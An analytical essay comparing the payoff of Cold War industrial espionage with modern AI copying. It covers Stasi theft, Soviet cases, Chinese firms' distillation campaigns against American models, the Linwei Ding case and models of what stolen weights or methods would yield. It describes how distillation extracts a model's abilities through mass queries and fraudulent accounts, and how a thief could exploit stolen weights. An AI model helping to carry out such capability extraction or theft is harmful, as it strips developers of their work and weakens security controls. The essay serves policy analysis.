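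Electronics received by far the most stolen information but lost ground, while mining received almost none and gained. Concluding from this table alone that espionage was useless would repeat the mistake in the earlier example of engines and batteries. Glitz and Meyersson instead asked whether the gap in electronics widened less after years with many stolen items than after years with few. The shares in the third column are rough because they depend on how one converts East German marks and how much of each sector's output one attributes to capital.

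### Which thefts paid, and what they displaced

From 1980 the Stasi's evaluators graded many of the items for quality, and they rated fewer than 3 per cent of those "very valuable". Glitz and Meyersson found that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the economic gain. If the same share applied to all the items, only about 240 of the 8,600 that arrived in an average year were very valuable. The number of terabytes stolen, which security firms report, is therefore a poor guide to how much a thief gains.

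Stolen information also raised productivity more in sectors where East Germany was closer to the West German level. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, since engineers who nearly understand a process can use partial information about it. But by the published averages, the sectors closest to West Germany were energy and water supply, coking and petroleum, mining, and food and tobacco, and all of them received few stolen items relative to their output. So the finding does not show that spies helped most in advanced technology, where people would most like to apply it to China.

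The theft also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Each additional stolen item per million euros of output was associated with 0.144 fewer East German patent applications per million euros over the next three years, a large effect given that the average sector filed only about 0.31. A factory manager who expected the Stasi to deliver a foreign design had less reason to fund an uncertain project at home, and engineers adapting a Western product had less time to design their own.

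Patents are an imperfect measure of research. An engineer cannot patent someone else's design, so patents could fall even if the laboratories stayed just as busy. But if research did fall, some of the gain from theft only replaced what East German engineers would have found themselves. In the 2017 draft, the economists simulated an East Germany without espionage, and the loss was smaller when they assumed that domestic patenting would rise to compensate.

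### The case that it was wasted

Historians who read the Stasi's files judged the programme much more harshly. Kristie Macrakis concluded that it failed because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin 2008) argues that East Germany largely wasted its economic spies' work because its industry could not use what they obtained.

Zatlin follows Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electrical engineer and gifted salesman who spied for the Stasi from the mid-1960s. Ronneberger helped smuggle in a laser-guided navigation system and get secret chip designs from the Japanese company Toshiba. Zatlin thinks even these successes made no difference, because East Germany still could not narrow the technology gap.

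By July 1985, after at least 15 years of stealing computer technology, East German officials were prepared to pass off foreign chips as proof of progress. That month, Ronneberger and a colleague were negotiating to buy 50,000 memory chips from a South Korean company, which wanted 2.70 to 3.20 marks for each. The East German producer charged 5.50 to 6.50. The Koreans agreed to print an East German maker's name on the chips, and Ronneberger's colleague let slip that the main purpose was to save face before the Politburo.

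The Stasi's suspicion and secrecy made things worse. When the West German police arrested one of the Stasi's suppliers, Ronneberger found a businessman to replace him. The replacement delivered hard-to-get goods so smoothly that a Stasi officer took him for a Western agent. The Stasi set traps for him for a year and found nothing, but the officer still refused to let Ronneberger deal with him. In 1981 the Stasi's economists wrote a report on the damage that official policy was doing to industry, and the minister had it destroyed.

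Zatlin and the economists disagree less than it seems. Espionage did not close the gap in electronics, as Zatlin shows, but the economists estimate that the gap would have been wider without it. An industry can use stolen designs badly and still do better than it would have without them. Zatlin's article covers one career and a great deal of context, so it cannot show what happened in the other 15 sectors, and it does not measure what East German firms would have produced without stolen technology.

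His evidence does suggest a problem with the economists' estimate. Ronneberger belonged to a different branch of the Stasi from the one that kept the register, and he delivered goods as well as designs. Glitz and Meyersson could account for legal imports but not smuggled ones. If the sectors that received more documents also received more smuggled equipment, their estimate would wrongly attribute some of the equipment's effect to the documents.

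### Three Soviet cases

No study like Glitz and Meyersson's exists for the Soviet Union, only histories of particular projects. Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), though the atomic bomb was the major exception.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium design in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. David Holloway, in his history *Stalin and the Bomb*, judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, so espionage saved it roughly two years. The later Soviet programme supports this estimate. In September 1951, Soviet physicists tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy. However, they had learned from the first test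 by then, so the date does not show exactly how long they would have taken alone.

Spies could not supply uranium or plutonium, so the Soviet Union had to mine ore and build reactors and a chemical plant, which took much of the time needed to make a bomb. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, recalled that uranium captured in Germany had saved about a year. The stolen design saved perhaps two years, a short time in the history of a technology but an important one when only one other country had the bomb.

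With computers, copying did more to preserve the gap than to close it. In the late 1960s the Soviet leadership decided to build machines compatible with IBM's System/360, partly to use its existing software. East Germany took a leading part, and according to Glitz and Meyersson, its experts had obtained and reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers by 1970, including the IBM 360. By 1973 the Robotron works in Dresden was making 80 to 100 computers a year. But IBM had announced the 360 in 1964 and its successor in 1970, so the bloc was copying a machine that IBM had already replaced. Copies of the successor appeared in the late 1970s, again about seven years after the original.

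A country that waits for the leader's product before starting its own is always behind by at least the time it takes to copy. If copying takes seven years, it helps a country twelve years behind but holds back one four years behind. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the fastest Soviet computer of the 1960s, opposed the switch to IBM's design. It is hard to say whether he was right, because Soviet factories had trouble making reliable components for any computer.

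The Soviet Union had details of quiet American submarine propellers but could do little with them until it bought the milling machines it lacked. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold it four, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls, in breach of CoCom export controls. Much quieter Soviet submarines entered service during the decade, but some had become quieter before the machines arrived, so the purchase does not explain the whole improvement. A thief with AI model weights but too little compute would be in much the same position as the Soviet shipyards before the purchase.

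### From East Germany to China

The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists reasons why the East German results may not apply today, including the planned economy, the trade embargo and the change in spying methods. It still describes them as relevant to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia, because how factories turn new information into higher productivity may not have changed much.

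The 13.3 per cent figure should not be applied to China. China had far more alternatives than East Germany, such as licences and foreign engineers, so it would have lost less without theft. But those channels also make stolen files more useful. An East German engineer with a Western process sheet often couldn't buy the machine it described, whereas CXMT could. Nobody has measured either of these opposing effects.

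Chinese firms also face competition, unlike East German state firms, which had no rivals to take their customers. A Chinese turbine or battery maker that ignores useful stolen technology may lose its market to a domestic rival, so it probably uses more of what it gets than an East German firm did. It can also sell the product abroad and take business from the victim, which East German firms rarely could. China's theft could therefore hurt its victims more than East Germany's did, even if it did no more to raise productivity.

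Hackers collect far more than the Stasi's informants did, but many of those informants were engineers who could recognise an important document, and East German firms had often asked for it. If a few hundred good items a year produced most of East Germany's gain, China's gain would depend more on which files it took than on how many. It could choose them better, as Su Bin did, or use software to pick out the few worth an engineer's time.

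Domestic research has not declined in China as it seems to have in East Germany. China's research spending has grown enormously during the decades of hacking, although without the theft it might have grown faster or gone to different projects. The time it takes to copy a design may matter more. A stolen design that takes seven years to reproduce is still worth having where China is fifteen years behind, as in some engines. But if China is one year behind and copying takes two, the copy would be out of date before it was finished, and Chinese engineers would do better to work on their own design.

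## Observed copying of AI models and AI trade secrets

Nearly all the publicly documented copying of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, has been done through distillation. In distillation, a company asks a model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can copy some of the model's abilities this way in weeks, without stealing any files, whereas engineers in the Soviet bloc took about seven years to reproduce an IBM computer.

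### How distillation works

A developer writes a large number of prompts in an area where its model is weak, such as repairing software. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them. It then throws out the bad answers, which is easiest in programming because a computer can run the code to check it. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the answers it kept, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The teacher can also grade the student's answers or write tasks for it to practise on.

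In the original distillation method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities. If the teacher gave the next word a 60 per cent chance of being "rises", 30 per cent for "falls" and 10 per cent for "stays", the student learned from all three numbers. A paying customer sees only the word the model produces. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this makes the original method impossible with models sold this way, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what companies now do.

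To test how much a student model can learn, *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on two sets of mathematics problems. On the easier set, school word problems, the model scored 3 per cent after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on worked solutions from Claude, GPT or Gemini. On the harder set, the worked solutions raised its score only from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent. Before any training, the model scored below 1 per cent on the school problems, so some of the gain there probably came from learning how to set out an answer.

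The size of the student model also matters. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. The scores below come from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Model | Parameters in use per token, billions | Competition maths (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
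| R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The science test is multiple choice with four options, so the smallest student did only a little better than guessing.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities, whereas distillation only makes the distiller's own model behave more like the original in the areas its prompts covered. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query, so a company can protect its best model by keeping it in-house or selling it only to chosen customers. A thief could still steal the weights of a model that has never been used outside the company.

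### The advisory of September 2026

The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American agency for civilian network security. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew, but do not allege that it ordered the campaigns. Distillation falls outside cyber-enabled industrial espionage in the strict sense, because a customer can violate a seller's terms of use without hacking its systems, but it raises the same question of how valuable copying is.

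The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale, like a count of stolen terabytes, is a poor measure of how much the companies gained. The agencies also state that distillation makes development "significantly" shorter and cheaper, but give no figures for the time or money saved.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Some of these dates are wrong, or at least loosely worded, because V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, both before mid-2025.

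| Models on the agencies' DeepSeek list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match the name of any OpenAI release. At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1, which rules them out as sources for the original V3 and R1. Three of them came out after mid-2025, when the distillation supposedly ended.

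The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek kept the same names for its updates, and tomwong001's *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* includes two of them, R1-0528 and V3.1, in its list of Chinese models. Most of the models on the agencies' list would then have existed early enough to be copied. But it was the first R1 that alarmed Washington and investors, and few of the models the agencies listed existed early enough to have helped with it.

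The claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the dates better. The agencies write that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 came out on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Fable, and Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Fable in that period. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the main stage of training a model that large usually takes months. Moonshot must therefore have built most of K3 before Fable was on sale, and Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of training, though those stages matter a great deal for coding and for work with software tools.

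### What the American companies reported

Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In June, the company made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter that Reuters saw. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the Alibaba campaign had lasted from 22 April to 5 June.

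Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange to estimate how much text Moonshot and MiniMax had collected. The table applies his assumption to all four companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens, billions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288–720 |

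For comparison, the Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its model on 20 billion tokens of example answers. Lambert thought that the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model in its later training, but that DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect. He may have slightly underestimated DeepSeek's data, because Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. However, DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers, and these were probably much shorter than MiniMax's coding sessions. DeepSeek, the best known of the four Chinese companies, used Claude by far the least.

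The data was cheap. Even the high estimate for MiniMax comes to about $5 million at $15 per million tokens, a typical price for the output of a mid-range Claude model.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying while the Chinese company was still training the model in question. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that can switch this quickly is unlikely to be left copying an obsolete model.

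Other American companies made similar complaints in February. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' answers, according to the legal site Just Security. Lawfare reported that Google had described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

Anthropic argued that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that this progress therefore does not prove that export controls on chips have failed. Anthropic supports those controls and competes with the companies it accused, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It was well placed to count the exchanges, but it could not see how much they improved the companies' models.

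### The replies

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Two Chinese government replies did not address Anthropic's figures. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own "technological self-reliance and strength". CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

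American officials disagree somewhat about the danger. The agencies wrote that distillation threatens American technological leadership. The day they published the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had taken a position between the two. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he wrote that the copies do not reproduce the originals' full abilities. However, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also wrote that they appear to match the originals at a fraction of the cost.

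Bessent's "never" is too strong, because a model trained on another model's output can surpass it if the developer adds enough good training of its own. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, although he believes Anthropic had trained Sonnet partly on Opus's output.

### How much distillation contributes

Independent researchers generally think distillation helps Chinese companies but is not the main reason for their progress. Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues this most clearly in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren writes that distilled answers mostly give a model a good start. The large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a computer can check and learns from the results. Another model's answers are of little use at that stage. In its work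 on R1, DeepSeek also trained a version without any such example answers. It learned to reason, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour.

Beren also argues that Chinese companies could replace distillation with problems that human experts have solved step by step. American companies pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for such problems. China has plenty of experts who could do this work, but distillation is much cheaper. If Beren is right, losing access to American models would raise Chinese companies' costs and delay them somewhat, but it wouldn't stop them. Zyphra distils models too, so Beren isn't a neutral observer, but the technical argument doesn't depend on that.

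Epoch AI looked at the Qwen students, Olmo 3, and the small "mini" models that OpenAI distils from its larger ones, and concluded that distillation might let a company reach similar abilities with several times less compute. It guessed that this would narrow, but not close, a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Epoch AI called the evidence patchy, and its examples mix savings in training data with savings in model size. Still, a several-fold saving is a large benefit, and harder to dismiss than Beren's account suggests.

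Mahmood (2026) argues the opposite in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute. Mahmood notes that the best Chinese models have consistently been a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and argues that a regular cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent work does. But two groups working independently would also stay a constant distance apart if they progressed at the same speed from different starting points. Epoch AI itself tentatively attributes the steady gap to a difference in compute between the two countries that has not changed much.

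K3 is strongest in coding, a field that Moonshot is known to have distilled. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's prompts concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools. K3 is close to the best American models in coding, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. This pattern suggests that distillation may have helped K3, but Moonshot would have trained hardest on coding anyway because customers pay for it.

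It is hard to tell by inspecting a model whether it was distilled from another. *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that companies keep distillation hidden, and that researchers have no standard data for measuring it and have to compare outputs instead. DeepSeek has identified itself as ChatGPT, which Mahmood treats as a sign that the company copied OpenAI. It may be, but a model could also learn to do this from the many ChatGPT answers on ordinary web pages.

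### Linwei Ding and Google's secrets

The best-known theft of AI trade secrets for use in China involved an insider. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The documents described how to build and run the data centres in which Google trains large AI models, including their chips, other hardware and software. The published accounts of the case do not mention model weights.

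A young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit Ding when he began copying documents. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. Mahmood quotes Ding as writing of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding understated the work involved. Zhisuan would have needed thousands of advanced chips, and people who could keep them running together, before the documents could be of much use.

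In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the others, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Mahmood's April brief states that Ding worked with Chinese intelligence officers, which does not fit that finding.

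On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

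The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Still, Ding easily copied documents for almost a year, and a better-organised thief with the same access might have found a buyer who already had the chips.

### Has a state stolen a frontier model's weights?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Mahmood thinks campaigns to steal American AI secrets are "no doubt underway", but his evidence on weights is that people inside AI companies reportedly believe foreign states regularly steal them. He also cites OpenAI's report that a Chinese group had been trying to break into the company since at least 2024 by sending its staff deceptive messages. According to CNN, Google's security researchers warned in September 2026 that hackers are increasingly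 targeting companies' AI models and source code. These suspicions and attempts don't establish that any theft succeeded.

A successful theft might well go undetected, as one of the hackers' footholds at OPM did for almost a year. Outsiders would find little evidence if the thief ran the stolen model only inside an intelligence agency. A Chinese company that published the stolen weights as its own would be more likely to get caught, because the owner could compare them with the original.

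The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that the companies behind them did not have Claude's weights. MiniMax would have had much less reason to send Claude 13 million questions if it could have run the model itself. Its sudden switch to Anthropic's new model also suggests that it did not already have a copy of that model. But a company short of chips might find it easier to buy answers than to run the model, and a spy agency that had stolen the weights might not share them with MiniMax.

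### How far behind China is

The most useful measure of the lag is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. It treats a test score as the result of a model's general ability and the test's difficulty. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50 per cent on it. The slope describes how quickly scores rise with ability. Once researchers place models from both countries on this scale, they can find out how long ago American models reached the ability of today's best Chinese model.

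Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were behind by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The newer figures in the table come from scaling01, a blogger who estimated K3's position from preliminary scores soon after its release.

| What it measures | Lag in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| K3 against American models of similar ability, on the ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
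| Chinese and American trend lines, on the ECI | 6.1 months |
| K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to coding and office tasks | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Forecast of the time China will need to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 months |

The first three rows measure how long ago American models were at China's current level. The last row is instead a forecast of when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese models reach that level in March 2027.

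Some accounts describe a smaller gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls it "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). But a small difference in scores can take months to make up, and other tests show a larger gap. Moonshot admitted that K3 was noticeably worse to use than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

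The true gap may also be larger than the table shows. American companies have unreleased models, and scaling01 thinks Chinese companies may be catching up with one generation while the Americans have moved on to the next.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best models with freely available weights, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by four months and 8 ECI points since January. But Epoch AI had measured the leading models' long-run rate of improvement at 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The two findings are consistent if the leading models had started improving faster, in which case a four-month lag is now a larger gap in ability than it used to be.

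China's lag of about five months in AI is much shorter than the 11 or 12 years for the J-20 and about 21 years for its engine, but China is still behind. K3 came months earlier than analysts had expected a Chinese model of its class, according to Fortune, yet the ECI estimates placed it behind American models already on sale.

Distillation could help explain why Chinese companies catch up quickly but stay behind, since they can use a new American model to improve their own within weeks but have to wait for its release. Their own research, done with less compute, could also explain this pattern. The best test would be for American companies to block distillation successfully for a year. If the lag grew from five months to eight and nothing else had changed, distillation would have been shortening it by about three months. If the lag hardly changed, Beren would be right that Chinese companies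 can replace the answers they get from American models with their own work. The result would be hard to interpret if the US government tightened its chip controls in the same year.

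## Estimates of what stolen AI weights or research would add

A hacker inside an AI company's network could take the model itself and the methods, data and code behind it, whereas distillation collects only the model's answers. Any estimate of the benefit from such a theft is still a forecast, but researchers have begun to measure some of the things it depends on, such as how fast training methods improve and how much a shortage of chips slows research.

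### What a thief could take

| Stolen item | What the thief still needs | What ends its value |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chips to run the model, and skilled people to improve it | Newer models, including the thief's own |
| Algorithmic secrets | Chips to train a new model, and researchers who can make the methods work together | Publication, or better methods |
| Training data | Chips to train a new model, and researchers to run the training | Better data |
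| Code | Similar chips, or engineers to adapt the code | A change of hardware |

Weights are the closest of these to a finished product, and they are compact. The parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, less than half of what the APT1 hackers took from a single organisation in ten months. A thief can run weights as they are, much as Sinovel could run stolen software on turbines it already had, which weakens the argument about absorptive capacity. But the thief needs chips to run them. Nvidia's widely used H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 35 of them to hold one copy of a model the size of K3.

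The argument about absorptive capacity applies again if the thief wants a better model than the one it stole. Outsiders can alter a model once they have its weights. The American company Perplexity, for example, used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 without the Chinese censorship, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding mentions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. But removing a restriction is much easier than making a model better at mathematics, which would require more reinforcement learning, with good tasks, many chips and people who know how to stop such training from going wrong.

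A thief with the weights could also distil the model, training a new "student" model on its outputs, much more effectively than a customer can. The thief would see the probability of every possible next word and could ask as many questions as its chips allowed, and the owner could not cut off its access. The student would have different weights from the original, so the owner could not prove the theft by comparing weights. A company that openly sold a stolen model would risk lawsuits and the kind of sanctions that stopped the chipmaker Jinhua, but it might get away with selling a student. An intelligence service that only wanted the stolen model for its own use would avoid the risks of selling it.

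Algorithmic secrets take up the least space, and an employee can memorize the main ideas. But the thief has to train a new model to benefit from them, which takes months. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) points out that much research on model design has simply made it possible to use more computing power. As models and chip clusters grow, memory runs out or training becomes unstable. Engineers learn to prevent these problems partly from their own failed runs, so some of what the thief needs is tacit knowledge.

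Stolen data can be worth more than stolen designs, at least for small models. Patel and Han trained small models, pairing public designs with public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains hardly depended on each other, so a thief could use the data without the matching designs. Patel and Han warn that large models may gain less from careful selection, because they have room for a lot of poor text.

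A full set of training data would be hard to copy unnoticed. At about four bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens take up 400 terabytes, more than 140 times the size of K3's weights. But most of the text comes from the web, where a hacker can collect it too. The software that selects the useful pages is small, and so are many of the worked problems that American companies buy from experts. A hacker who stole only the software and those problems would get much of the benefit.

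Code contains the methods in exact form, including details that nobody put in a report. It is also written for particular hardware. Google and Amazon make their own AI chips, and a Chinese company would have to rewrite code for those chips before using it on Huawei's. AI is making such rewriting easier. Jeffrey Ding describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, although for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. As code becomes easier to write, more of the value of stolen code will lie in the methods it reveals.

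### Weights or methods

To compare the value of weights and methods, one needs to know how much of AI progress comes from better methods and how much from more compute (chips and computing time). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this with the statistical scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

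where *b* stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same training recipe. On average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The three families gave such different values of *k* that the true factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

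The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so on the central estimate, better methods account for a little over half of the progress. A company eight months behind that stole all of the leader's methods but got no more chips would close about 4.3 months of the gap after training a new model. The effect would be the same as multiplying its compute by 6^(8/12), or 3.3. With the full range of 1 to 50, the multiplier would range from 1, which means no gain, to 14. Stolen weights would close the whole gap immediately, but stolen methods would also help with every model the thief trained afterwards.

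Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best of their time, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Seven months earlier, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) had argued that most gains have historically come from using more compute. The two statements may be compatible, since *2028* looked back over more than a decade. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to find better methods. But if better methods now drive most progress, a thief with a moderate number of chips has more to gain from stealing methods.

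Such a thief could manage a run of 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 32,000 of them could finish the run in three months. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that unsupervised companies with far fewer chips than the leaders might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models but probably not the strongest, such as Fable.

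Stolen weights also lose their value quickly because imitators improve so fast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, examined the most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold each year. At that rate, eight months after a theft, a company could train a model as good as the stolen one with 6 to 15 times less compute than at the time of the theft. The estimate includes the later stages of training, and some of the saving may come from distillation, so it does not show how fast a follower could improve without copying.

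A thief with few chips may gain less from stolen methods than the leader did. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become more useful as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with an older design, the LSTM, it made training about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. If the advantage grows steadily between those points, someone with a fifth of the larger amount of compute would get a 16-fold gain instead of 28-fold, so the method would still be well worth stealing.

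AI companies treat their methods as valuable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic gave up little by removing it, so the decision does not show how large that acceleration would have been.

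### A worked example

A hypothetical example can show how the payoff from theft depends on what the thief can do with a stolen model. Suppose the thief starts 8 months behind the leader and advances at 0.7 times the leader's pace. Without theft, it would be 11.6 months behind after a year (8 + 12 × 0.3).

Suppose instead that it steals the leader's newest model but can only run it. On the first day, it has the best model in the world. Its own research continues as before and catches up with the stolen model after about 11 months (8/0.7). The stolen model is then no longer useful to it, and after a year it is 11.6 months behind the leader, as it would have been without the theft.

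If the thief can build on the stolen model, its own improvements start from the leader's level. After a year it is only 3.6 months behind, and the theft has given it a lasting gain of 8 months. The same weights therefore help a thief more if it has people who can improve them, as the theory of absorptive capacity would predict.

The stolen model might also speed up the thief's research by writing code or running experiments. The table shows the gap after a year if the speed-up lasts the whole year and the leader's pace does not change.

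| Speed-up from the stolen model | Thief's pace | Gap if it can only run the model | Gap if it can build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 11.6 months behind | 3.6 months behind |
| 1.2 times | 0.84 | 9.9 months behind | 1.9 months behind |
| 1.5 times | 1.05 | 7.4 months behind | 0.6 months ahead |
| 2 times | 1.40 | 3.2 months behind | 4.8 months ahead |

A 1.2-times speed-up in AI progress is the most realistic estimate for recent models. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is just one part of research and research also depends on compute. A thief that already had good tools would gain less. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies use American models in their AI research, so a stolen model would help them only to the extent that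 it was better than the models they can already use.

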